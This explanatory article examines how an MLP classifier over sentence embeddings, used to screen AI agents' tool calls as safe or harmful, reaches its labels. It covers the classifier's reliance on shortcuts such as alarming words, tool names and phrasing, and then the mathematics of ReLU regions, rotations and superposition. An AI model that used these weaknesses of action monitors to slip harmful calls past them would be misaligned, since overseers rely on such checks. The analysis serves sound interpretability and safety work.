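# Which features of an embedding drive the action label an MLP classifier predicts

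## The classifier and the explanation it does not give

An embedding classifier sorts texts, images or other inputs into categories in two stages. First, a large pretrained network, the encoder, turns the input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Then a much smaller network predicts a label from that list. Developers like this design because they have to train only the small network, which takes little data and computing.

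One use of such a classifier is to screen the actions of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools such as a mail server or a file system. Before a call runs, the classifier labels it safe or harmful, and other software can block the harmful ones. The classifier gives a score with each label but no reason. A person cannot find the reason by reading the embedding, because its individual numbers have no agreed meaning. Researchers have several methods for working out which features of an embedding produced a label, but not all of them measure the same thing.

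### From text to label

*Agent Action Guard* (Vadlapati, 2025) describes such a classifier, small enough to follow from end to end. It screens tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a standard message format that connects language models to tools. Each proposed call is a short structured record of the tool's name, address and parameters. The encoder, a public model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns the record's text into 384 numbers.

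The encoder, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, has six layers and about 22.7 million parameters, according to its Hugging Face page. It splits the text into word pieces (short words, or fragments of longer ones) and ignores everything after the 256th piece. It then computes a vector for each remaining piece, averages the vectors and rescales the average to length 1. Because of the averaging, no word has its own position in the result, and a word's effect may be spread over all 384 numbers.

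The small network is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and since it sits on top of the encoder people call it the head. With *x* for the embedding, a head with one hidden layer computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad z = W_2 h + b_2$$

The first formula describes the hidden layer. Each unit multiplies the 384 numbers by its own 384 weights, sums the products and adds a constant. ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps the result if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise, so for any given text a unit is either on or off. Vadlapati does not name the function between the layers, but ReLU is the common choice. For example, the safety head in *SafeSpec* (2026) is a two-layer ReLU network that turns a language model's internal state into a single safety score.

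The second formula produces one raw score per label, called a logit, which can be any real number. Softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Agent Action Guard has three labels: safe, harmful and unethical. If their logits were 0.5, 2.5 and 1.0, softmax would give probabilities of 0.10, 0.74 and 0.16, and the classifier would return "harmful" with a confidence of 0.74. The logit margin is the difference between the winning logit and that of another chosen label, here 2.0 over "safe" and 1.5 over "unethical". Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged.

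### Agent Action Guard in two versions

Vadlapati posted the preprint twice, and its best-known figures come from different versions. Vadlapati (2025) posted the first, *Agent Action Classifier*, in October and called it a proof of concept. Its classifier has a hidden layer of 512 units and a reported accuracy of 100%. Only the December version includes the count of 123 labelled actions, and its classifier has a smaller hidden layer and lower accuracy.

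| | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled actions | "small", no count | 123 |
| Hidden layer size | 512 | 128 |
| Passes through the training data | 6 | 2 |
| Best accuracy | 100% | 90.32% |
| Parameters in the head, if it has one hidden layer and three labels | 198,659 | 49,667 |

The parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes. The October head has 384 × 512 weights into the hidden layer, 512 × 3 weights out of it, and 515 constants, for a total of 198,659 parameters. Vadlapati tuned the number of layers but does not give the number chosen, so the true totals may be higher.

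An accuracy of 90.32% matches 28 correct answers out of 31, and 31 is about a quarter of 123. If the classifier was tested on 31 actions, each one changes the accuracy by more than three percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 75% to 97%. The October figure probably comes from a similarly small test set. Vadlapati, an independent researcher and the sole author, acknowledges that the evaluation is illustrative and that the dataset does not represent the range of things agents do.

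The project is now an installable package, *Agent Action Guard*, whose PyPI page advertises that it blocks harmful calls with "no human in the loop required". The package takes a key for an embedding service, so its encoder may differ from the one in the preprints. Without human review, nobody will notice when the classifier blocks a call because of something irrelevant.

### What "harmful" could rest on

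Vadlapati shows two sample rows from the dataset. In one, labeled "safe", the agent asks a weather service for current conditions in New York City. In the other, labeled "harmful", the agent uses a messaging service to send someone the text "You will regret crossing me. Watch your back."

The two calls differ in almost every way. The second contains menacing words, names a different tool, is longer, and would frighten a person. A classifier could label both calls correctly by relying on any one of these differences. The table adds four invented calls whose predicted labels would depend on which difference the classifier relies on.

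| Proposed call | Alarming word | Tool's name | Length | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat by messaging service (sample row) | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| New York weather (sample row) | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Kill a frozen program | harmful | safe | safe | safe |
| "Happy birthday" by messaging service | safe | harmful | safe | safe |
| Weather for forty cities | safe | safe | harmful | safe |
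| Replace the only copy of a customer list with an empty file | safe | safe | safe | harmful |

A developer wants only the last column, but the other three are plausible. On wording, Vadlapati observes that the October classifier reliably recognises malicious instructions "when those instructions contain harmful terms". This observation doesn't cover malicious instructions without such terms.

Tool names have also caused errors in AGrail, a guardrail with a different design in which a large language model judges each command. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) analyzes AGrail's mistakes. In 15 of the false alarms, AGrail flagged ordinary file counting and directory listing that used commands such as find and ls. Six more involved harmless actions in a context with words like sudo, which signals administrator rights.

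The evidence that length drives the label is weaker. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) measured how well simple scores separate safe from unsafe chatbot responses, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a score ranks a random safe response above a random unsafe one, with 0.5 for guessing. Response length alone reached 0.529, 0.595 and 0.554 on three datasets. Twelve surface features, including length, punctuation and letter case, reached 0.561, 0.640 and 0.615. Linear classifiers trained on embeddings did better, scoring from 0.632 to 0.857 depending on the dataset and on which of four encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produced the embeddings. So the embeddings held more than surface form, but length and style did carry some information about the label. A head trained on such data could improve its predictions by using them if the encoder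 preserves them. Kadadekar also controlled for the prompts behind the responses on two of the datasets. Without that control, the prompt alone could predict the label well, so topic may also drive the label.

Accuracy cannot show which rule a classifier uses when the cues occur together in the data, because every rule then gets the same answers right. Testing on held-out rows does not help if they come from the same source and contain the same patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the general point that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute very different things, one using features that generalise and the other a brittle shortcut.

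In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on the internal states of language models to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but the classifiers detected between 0% and 43% of malicious prompts from two other collections.

To test what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite malicious prompts to remove the harm but keep the grammar, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. The classifiers recognised only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as benign. When GPT-4o then rephrased the same harmless requests, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%, so the original phrasing had been causing the false alarms. Violent-sounding words also caused them. The classifiers wrongly flagged 40% to 80%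 of a set of innocent questions containing such words, such as how to kill a Python process. These percentages don't carry over to an MLP head on sentence embeddings, but the failure might, because an MLP can represent any rule that a linear classifier can, and training rewards it for shortcuts in the same way.

Like accuracy, confidence does not show which features drove a prediction, because softmax computes it from the logits alone. In the simplest case, a logit is a sum of contributions. If the logit for "harmful" is 2.5, then 2.3 could come from the alarming words and 0.2 from the tool's name, or the reverse, and the confidence would be 0.74 either way.

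The small dataset makes the problem worse because its 123 embeddings span at most 123 of the 384 dimensions, leaving at least 261 in which no row has any component. Adding a vector that lies entirely in those dimensions to a hidden unit's weights would not change the unit's output, the label or the confidence score for any row, but it could change the output for a new text. Many different classifiers therefore fit all the available evidence as well as the one Vadlapati trained.

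This ambiguity affects any result that relies on the labels. In the December version, Vadlapati uses the classifier to judge how often other models take harmful actions, and reports a score of 74.67% for the language model GPT-OSS-20B. If the classifier responds to tool names, that score also depends on them.

### The questions an explanation may answer

Vadlapati asks for explanations in both versions, but changes what the classifier would highlight. In the October version, it "should return a short rationale or highlight tokens that influenced the decision". In the December version, it could offer concise rationales or highlight "influential features". Tokens are pieces of the text, but features may be something inside the embedding.

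The dataset has a field for a written rationale, which is blank in the sample row about the weather. For the threatening message, the field holds "Promotes cyberbullying and harassment", which is a person's reason for assigning the label and has no connection to the weights of the head. Larger datasets may have no rationales at all. For *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues collected 4,939 actions on websites, each marked as safe, low risk or high risk. The language models they fine-tuned on these actions output only the risk level, because there were no rationales to train on.

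An explanation in terms of the embedding can use individual coordinates, such as the 17th and 203rd of the 384 numbers, or directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates. A direction may match a concept that people recognise, such as hostility. An explanation in terms of words must also account for the encoder, which has 22.7 million parameters. All three kinds of explanation can be true of the same prediction. For example, the words "Watch your back" might move the embedding along a hostility direction that is spread over two hundred coordinates. Someone who wants to know why a message was blocked needs the words, while a developer who wants to repair the head may find the direction more useful.

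An explanation may cover one prediction or the classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset, and neither follows from the other. The tool's name could be the most influential feature on average and still have played no part in the label on the threatening message. With three labels, the explanation also depends on which alternative the predicted label is compared with. A feature that adds 2 to the logits of both "harmful" and "unethical" helps explain why the label was not "safe", but not why it was "harmful" rather than "unethical". Barez and colleagues add that methods for scoring inputs indicate which inputs matter to a prediction, but not necessarily how the network uses them.

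Agent Action Guard is a classifier that runs separately from the agent's language model and has its own encoder. Explaining why it flagged the threatening message therefore doesn't explain why the agent tried to send it, though the two explanations are easy to confuse.

It is harder to tell what a correct prediction reflects when the vector comes from inside the agent. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes classifiers that use a language model's internal state just before it acts to predict whether it needs a tool and how risky the next step is. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues used such a state to predict which tool a request calls for. A separate sentence encoder that saw only the request did about as well. A correct prediction might therefore reflect the model's choice of tool, or just the subject of the request.

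In game playing, the classifier can be the system that acts, so explaining its label also explains the action. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) compress the screen of an Atari game into 16 numbers, which the game-playing program maps to a move. They also train decision trees to imitate the program, but an explanation of a tree applies to the program only to the extent that the two agree.

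## How a ReLU network turns an embedding into a label

The head of an embedding classifier is small enough that anyone with its weights can write out its arithmetic in full. For any one embedding, the arithmetic is linear, so each logit is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant. But the weights in this sum change from one embedding to another, so the exact formula for one prediction may not hold for the next.

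### The linear rule behind one prediction

To write out the arithmetic, let $D(x)$ be a diagonal matrix with one entry per hidden unit: 1 if the unit is on for the embedding $x$, and 0 if it is off. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1)$ equals $D(x)(W_1 x + b_1)$, and the logits become

$$z = W_2 D(x) W_1\, x + \big[\,W_2 D(x) b_1 + b_2\,\big]$$

The product $W_2 D(x) W_1$ contains the local weights, one for each label-coordinate pair. If the December version of Agent Action Guard has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, this product has three rows and 384 columns. For a given tool call, 1,152 local weights and three constants then reproduce the logits exactly.

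All embeddings with the same on/off pattern form an activation region and share local weights and constants. Each hidden unit has a flat boundary where its input is zero, so a region is a convex shape with flat sides. Knauth (2020), in *The Self-Simplifying Machine*, proves that these boundaries stay fixed in a network with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, a later unit's boundary depends on which earlier units are on.

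*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses this algebra in an explanation method called OpenBox. The method runs each training example through the network, records its on/off pattern and computes the linear rule for each new pattern. The row of local weights for a label explains the prediction. The weights of the hidden units whose boundaries enclose the region explain why the example falls in that region.

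Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's predictions on altered copies of an input. On photographs of coats and pullovers, LIME's predictions were far from the network's, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox's predictions matched the network's on every image, as the algebra guarantees for ReLU and other activation functions made of straight pieces. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* that a smooth function must be approximated with straight pieces, which can multiply the number of regions.

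### A classifier with two coordinates

A toy classifier with two coordinates and two hidden units shows how the local rules behave. Its logit margin, the score for "harmful" minus the score for "safe", is

$$m(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The label is "harmful" if $m$ is positive and "safe" otherwise. One hidden unit, the sum unit, is on when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1. The other, the difference unit, is on when $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$.

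At the point (2, 1) the sum unit outputs 2 and the difference unit outputs 1, so the margin is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 and the label is "harmful". Both units are on, so dropping the ReLUs gives the local rule:

$$2(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - (x_1 - x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2 - 2$$

Monke and colleagues distinguish a feature's effect, which is its local weight, from its contribution, which is that weight times the feature's value. Here $x_1$ has an effect of 1 and a contribution of 1 × 2 = 2, and $x_2$ has an effect of 3 and a contribution of 3 × 1 = 3. The contributions and the constant of −2 add up to the margin of 3.

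The two units have four on/off patterns, each with its own rule:

| Sum unit | Difference unit | Region | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, $x_1 > x_2$ | $x_1 + 3x_2 - 2$ | harmful if $x_1 + 3x_2 > 2$, otherwise safe |
| on | off | $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, $x_1 \le x_2$ | $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$ | harmful |
| off | on | $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, $x_1 > x_2$ | $-x_1 + x_2$ | safe |
| off | off | $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, $x_1 \le x_2$ | $0$ | safe |

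Raising a coordinate can increase the margin for one input and decrease it for another, in which case no single description of its effect holds for the whole classifier. At (0.5, 0), only the difference unit is on, the margin is −0.5 and the label is "safe". Raising $x_1$ from there lowers the margin until it reaches −1 at $x_1 = 1$. Beyond that point the sum unit is also on, so raising $x_1$ further increases the margin, and the label changes to "harmful" once $x_1$ passes 2.

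A coordinate's local contribution can also differ from the amount the margin would lose if that coordinate were set to 0. At (2, 1), $x_1$ contributes 2, but setting it to 0 switches off both units and lowers the margin from 3 to 0. The amounts differ because the rule $x_1 + 3x_2 - 2$ stops applying once $x_1$ falls to the value of $x_2$. Other scores, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, measure contributions relative to a chosen reference input and can give different numbers.

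The contribution of 2 is also the net of two opposing effects, since $x_1$ adds 4 to the margin through the sum unit and subtracts 2 through the difference unit. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes explanations that follow subsets of hidden units in this way, which separates the evidence for a label from the evidence against it. In the toy classifier at (2, 1), the sum unit contributes +4 to the margin and the difference unit contributes −1.

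Local weights cannot explain some predictions. In the region where both units are off, which Knauth calls a trivial region, every local weight is zero and the margin is constant. The point (0.2, 0.5) gets the label "safe" because its coordinates are too small to turn on the sum unit, which can be seen only from the region's boundaries.

The constant can matter a great deal in larger networks too. *SpecXAI* (Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to compress and rebuild pictures of rotated squares. The constants produced the bulk of each square, and the weighted inputs only corrected its edges. A list of the largest coordinate contributions would have left out most of what that network did.

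### Why the margin is the better target

An explanation could target the probability of a label, its logit or the margin over another label. The probability is a poor choice because softmax flattens out when the classifier is confident. With two labels, the probability of "harmful" is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, and its sensitivity to a coordinate is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}$$

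At (2, 1) the probability is 0.95 and the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.045. The point (4, 3) lies in the same region and has the same local weights, but its margin is 11 and the factor is about 0.000017. Both coordinates would seem 2,700 times less important at (4, 3) if measured by their effect on the probability, but only because the classifier is more confident there. Chu and colleagues encountered this in a network that distinguished ankle boots from bags. The network gave most images a probability of almost exactly 0 or 1, so LIME had little change in the predictions to learn from.

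A single logit avoids the flattening, but *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without affecting the probabilities. Suppose the toy classifier's logits are $m$ for "harmful" and 0 for "safe". Adding $5x_1$ to both changes the local weight of $x_1$ in the "harmful" logit at (2, 1) from 1 to 6, but every input keeps the same label and confidence.

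*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters an image classifier by adding the same function to every logit. The altered logits depend strongly on one corner of the network's final feature grid, which radically changes the heatmap of important image areas but leaves the softmax output the same. The margin between two logits also stays the same, because the added function cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

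With three labels, the margin depends on which other label is used for comparison. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) explains a label $c$ relative to another label $c'$ by subtracting the local weights of $c'$ from those of $c$. It then averages these differences over all the other labels to get one score per feature.

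Averaging a coordinate's effect over the rival labels can hide differences between them. Suppose a coordinate has local weights of 1 for "harmful", −1 for "safe" and 3 for "unethical". Raising it increases the "harmful" score by 2 per unit relative to "safe" and decreases it by 2 per unit relative to "unethical". The average for "harmful" is zero, even though the coordinate affects both comparisons. An explanation of a blocked call should therefore name the rival label, which will usually be "safe".

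Anyone who can submit embeddings and read the label probabilities can also recover the local weights, because the logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities equals the margin between them. The unknowns are 384 weights, one per coordinate, and a constant, so 385 suitable embeddings from one region determine them. Cong and colleagues use more equations than unknowns, because the equations are then inconsistent if some of the embeddings come from another region.

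### How many regions, and how much order in them

A head with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ on/off patterns, which for 128 units is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Inputs with few coordinates allow far fewer. With two coordinates, for example, 128 units allow at most 8,257 patterns, because 128 lines divide a plane into at most that many pieces. An embedding with 384 coordinates has more coordinates than the head has units, so the maximum stays at $2^{128}$. According to *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025), the maximum generally grows polynomially with the size of the hidden layers but exponentially with their number.

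Real data occupy only a small share of the possible regions, but there may still be too many to read. Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden units on 20,000 two-dimensional points, which produced 266 of about 4.2 million possible activation patterns. In two networks with ten hidden units, 8,000 clothing images produced 78 and 23 of 1,024 possible patterns. When Chu and colleagues forced the weights to be sparse and non-negative, a single region contained more than 98% of the training images of coats and pullovers, so the network was close to being one linear classifier.

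Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues found the opposite in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020), where they trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on credit data with 35 features. The roughly 7,900 training rows fell into 7,423 regions, so almost every row had its own linear rule. Of these regions, 98.2% held a single row or rows with only one label. They question how reliable the rules in such small regions are. Each rule matches the network exactly within its region, but the region has no examples with a different label to check the rule against.

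An action classifier's head is shallower than that network, but its regions could be just as small. Two embeddings share a region only if each of the 128 units is active for both or inactive for both. If two similar tool calls had an independent 5% chance of differing on each unit, only about one such pair in 700 would share a region. Real units are correlated, so the fraction would be higher by an unknown amount. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) links the number of occupied regions in networks with one hidden layer to how well they generalise. The paper calls controlling that number without strong assumptions a major open problem, and measures it by experiment instead.

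Cheng, Na and Li (2026) merge regions in *REALM* because, they argue, exact regions may be so specific to single inputs that their explanations can't be compared. They train a wide network with one hidden layer to imitate a deeper one, group the wide network's on/off patterns into a few clusters and fit a linear model to each cluster. This gives a short list of rules that only approximate the original network.

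The number of regions may also overstate how disordered the network is, because the formulas in neighbouring regions differ by only one unit's term. If units switched on in groups that matched kinds of input, thousands of regions could amount to a few broad rules. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) found signs of such grouping in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units to predict a number from synthetic data in 25 or 50 clusters, without giving the networks cluster labels. The number depended on different directions in the input for each cluster.

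Abedsoltan and colleagues counted a unit as specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely along one cluster's centre and predictive directions. Across three experiments, 16% to 24% of the active ReLU units met this test, but almost none did when the weights' directions were randomised. With 25 clusters, 66% of the specialised units drew more than half of their activation energy (their mean squared output) from their own cluster. With 50 clusters, more than 99% did.

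The researchers also grouped inputs by how much each active unit contributed and fitted a separate predictor to each group. Some of these predictors were almost as accurate as those fitted with the true clusters, so the hidden units encoded the cluster structure.

In an action classifier, similar units might be active mainly for messages or mainly for file operations. A coordinate whose effect changed sign between regions would then have opposite effects for messages and files, which a developer could understand. But these experiments used well-separated synthetic clusters and a regression task, and at least three quarters of the active ReLU units did not specialise. Embeddings of tool calls may not form such clean clusters, and a head trained on 123 of them has far less data to learn the grouping from.

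### Exact weights without readable terms

How much a local rule explains depends on its inputs. Chu and colleagues could draw their local weights as pictures because each weight corresponded to a pixel. For ankle boots, the weights highlighted the ankle and heel. For coats and pullovers, the network classified 86.8% of test images correctly, compared with 83.9% for logistic regression, but its weights formed a cluttered picture that was harder to interpret. In the credit data of Sudjianto and colleagues, each weight corresponded to a named column.

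Unlike pixels or named table columns, an embedding's individual coordinates have no meaning a reader can recognize. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 rescales its 384-coordinate output to length 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 0.05. If the 17th coordinate of a blocked message has a value of 0.05 and a local weight of 0.8, it adds 0.04 to the margin of "harmful" over "safe". Listing the contributions of all 384 coordinates and a constant would account for the whole margin, but the person whose message was blocked would still not know whether the cause was the threat or the name of the messaging tool.

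## Why coordinates and weights do not name the deciding features

Developers often can't make an exact list of 384 contributions readable by working out what each coordinate means. A contribution of 0.04 from the 17th coordinate would be an explanation if that coordinate measured hostility, but the axes of an embedding are largely arbitrary, and many different sets of coordinates hold the same information. Large weights can also mislead, since a classifier may use a coordinate only to cancel noise in another one.

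### Rotating the embedding

The head can absorb any rotation of the embedding. Let $Q$ be a rotation matrix, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. Suppose the encoder produced $Qx$ instead of $x$, and the head had the first-layer weights $W_1 Q^\top$ instead of $W_1$. Then

$$(W_1 Q^\top)(Qx) + b_1 = W_1 x + b_1$$

Every hidden unit receives the same input as before, so every text keeps its logits, label and confidence score. But the coordinates and their weights have changed, and so has each coordinate's share of the prediction.

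In the toy classifier, the local rule at the point (2, 1) is $x_1 + 3x_2 - 2$, and the two coordinates contribute 2 and 3 to the margin. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates

$$u_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The point (2, 1) becomes (2.12, −0.71), and the local weights become 2.83 and 1.41. The contributions become 6 and −1. They still add up to 5 and the margin is still 3, but the second coordinate now counts against "harmful" instead of providing most of the evidence for it. Turning the axes by about 72 degrees would make one coordinate contribute all 5. The first coordinate's contribution can range from −1.04 to 6.04, depending on the angle.

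The 45-degree axes happen to suit this classifier because its two hidden units have perpendicular weight vectors, so the sum unit depends only on $u_1$ and the difference unit only on $u_2$. In a head with 128 hidden units, the weight vectors will usually meet at many other angles, and no rotation can then give each unit its own axis.

Much of an encoder's training does not favor any particular set of axes. Developers commonly train sentence encoders by comparing pairs of texts using the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and rotating all the embeddings together does not change these angles.

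### Models that differ by a rotation

Separately trained language models seem to end up with different axes. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model, each trained from a different random starting point. At each stage of processing, the model represents a piece of text as a vector of 512 numbers. McCann ran the same text through pairs of versions and computed the rotation that best mapped one version's vectors onto the other's.

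The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation is 32.00. The versions also differed by more than the order of their coordinates, since the closest reordering was at a distance of 29.6, the same as for a random rotation.

Two models with nothing in common would also produce a random-looking fit, so McCann checked whether the vectors matched after rotation. The check used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild vectors from a few directions at a time. In the middle and later layers, before the rotation, an autoencoder trained on one version rebuilt the other versions' vectors worse than guessing their average would. After the rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of their variance.

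Before rotation, the autoencoder's individual features responded to the same text in two versions with an average correlation near zero. Rotation raised that average to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. It therefore accounts for much of the difference between the versions, but not all of it.

Axes also drift during a single training run. In the one layer McCann tested, the directions of the vectors differed about half as much between an early checkpoint and the final one as they did between separate runs.

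*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports similar freedom in 12-layer language models. Two models trained from different starting points matched in the directions their output layers read, but the axes along which they represented concepts were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated axes. Oskin also chose random axes before training and added a penalty that pushed the earlier layers to use them. The models did so with no loss in performance.

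Both studies examined the internal states of language models, so they apply most directly to classifiers that read an agent's internal state. Sentence encoders may differ from one another in other ways. Still, if a developer retrained an encoder and its head, the new classifier could produce the same labels from coordinates with entirely different meanings. A note that coordinate 17 tracks hostility would then be useless.

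### Axes that training makes special

Adam, a common training algorithm, scales the updates for each coordinate separately, so training treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, cites earlier findings that training gives language models a "privileged basis", in which some coordinate axes behave differently from the rest. Guda adds that these findings describe the axes only by their unusual statistics, not by any function.

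Text embeddings have unusual coordinates too, but most of these seem to matter little. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) reports between 1 and 32 coordinates with extreme average values in each of six encoders. In five encoders, removing these coordinates affected document retrieval no more than removing the same number of ordinary ones. The exception was E5-Mistral, which scored slightly higher with its 32 extreme coordinates removed (0.651) than with 32 ordinary coordinates removed (0.626).

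Some developers deliberately give the coordinates an order. Matryoshka training teaches an encoder to produce embeddings whose first 64, 128 or 256 coordinates also work on their own. In the follow-up study *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) found that this training makes the first coordinates vary much more than the others. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) tested three such encoders on texts with known categories. A text's nearest neighbours were more likely to share its category when the comparison used the first coordinates than when it used the last ones or a shuffled selection. Rotating these embeddings would destroy a real pattern, but that pattern shows only that the early coordinates hold more information, not what any one of them means.

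In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) provide more direct evidence for meaningful coordinates. For each of several linguistic properties, they had a language model write 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. For negation, an example is "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". For polarity, one sentence replaces a word with its opposite, as in "She passed the exam" and "She failed the exam".

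Karwa and Singh embedded the sentences with BERT, an older language model whose embeddings have 768 coordinates, and ranked the coordinates by how well they separated the two sentences in each pair. Coordinate 544 ranked first for negation and coordinate 431 for polarity. A logistic regression classifier reached 95% of its full accuracy with the top 11 coordinates on negation and the top 8 on polarity. With the 100 lowest-ranked coordinates, its accuracy was 58% on negation and 56% on polarity, not much better than guessing.

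The number of coordinates needed varied greatly between encoders:

| Property | BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 11 | 6 | 26 |
| Polarity | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| Tense | 11 | 76 | 17 |
| Intensifier ("easy" or "surprisingly easy") | 19 | 4 | 347 |
| Active or passive voice | 30 | 1 | 263 |

The top coordinates were not specific to one property either. Coordinate 96 of BERT is among the top ten for both negation and polarity, and the 25 best coordinates for tense classified negation with 91% accuracy. Karwa and Singh also ranked coordinates on control pairs, which are pairs of unrelated sentences with no consistent difference between them. The top 25 from this ranking were close to an arbitrary choice, yet they classified tense with 91.5% accuracy. Many small sets of coordinates can therefore classify tense, but the 100 ranked lowest for tense did no better than guessing.

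Karwa and Singh trained a new classifier on each selection of coordinates, so these results show where information about a property is available, but not which coordinates a classifier with access to all 768 would use.

### More features than coordinates

No rotation of the axes can give every feature its own axis if the encoder stores more features than it has coordinates. A space with 384 coordinates has room for only 384 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.05, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Among 10,000 random directions, probably no pair would overlap by more than 0.3.

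Storing features as overlapping directions is called superposition. A small example fits three features into two coordinates by pointing them 120 degrees apart:

| Feature present | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1 | 0 |
| File deletion | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Payment | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A hidden unit can detect a feature by using that feature's direction as its weights. If only a threat is present, the units for threat, deletion and payment compute 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the threat unit is active, which is correct. If a threat and a deletion are both present, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the threat and deletion units each output 0.5 instead of 1. The overlap between directions therefore causes little error as long as the features rarely occur together.

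Neither coordinate here represents a single feature. A negative $x_1$ could mean a deletion or a payment, and a contribution from $x_1$ mixes evidence for a threat with evidence against a deletion and a payment. Rotating the axes cannot give each feature its own coordinate, because there are three feature directions and only two axes.

### Many sets of coordinates do the same job

Classifiers of text embeddings can work well without many of the coordinates. In a 2025 study, Takeshita and colleagues removed a random half of the coordinates from the embeddings of six encoders, then trained logistic regression classifiers on the rest for 12 datasets. Averaged over ten random selections, the classifiers kept between 95.4% and 98.2% of their original scores, depending on the encoder. The figure was 97.4% for Paraphrase-MiniLM, whose embeddings have 384 coordinates, like those in Agent Action Guard.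 The ten selections gave similar results, so it hardly mattered which half the researchers removed.

One possible reason is that the coordinates nearly duplicate each other. Takeshita and colleagues tested this by training two encoders and measuring them at several points during training. Correlations between the coordinates weakened over time, but embeddings cut in half kept about the same share of their full retrieval performance. Duplication therefore did not seem to explain the result.

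The researchers then removed coordinates one at a time. For Paraphrase-MiniLM, removing any one of 182 coordinates improved the average classification score, while removing any one of the other 202 lowered it. They conclude that random removal lowers performance only slightly because it takes out harmful coordinates along with helpful ones. However, all the scores fell between about 0.622 and 0.624, so some of the coordinates may have seemed helpful or harmful only by chance.

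Features that are spread out would also produce this robustness. If a feature's direction has similar-sized components in all 384 coordinates, a random half of them keeps about half of its squared length, which may be enough to tell two classes apart. Takeshita and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of random truncation to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, whose proof uses random projections to map vectors to fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. In their study, encoders trained without Matryoshka tolerated truncation at least as well as encoders trained with it, until about 80% of the coordinates were removed.

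The amount of redundancy depends on the encoder and the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, cut embeddings to their first 128 coordinates and measured how well clusters of the shortened embeddings matched known topics. The score fell by about 0.8 points for gte-Qwen2, which normally produces 3,584 coordinates, and by about 13 points for E5-large, which produces 1,024.

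On classification, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.34 with only two coordinates, higher than the 75.69 that E5-large reached with all 1,024. Tsukagoshi and Sasano also tried random selections of coordinates and found no differences that would affect their results.

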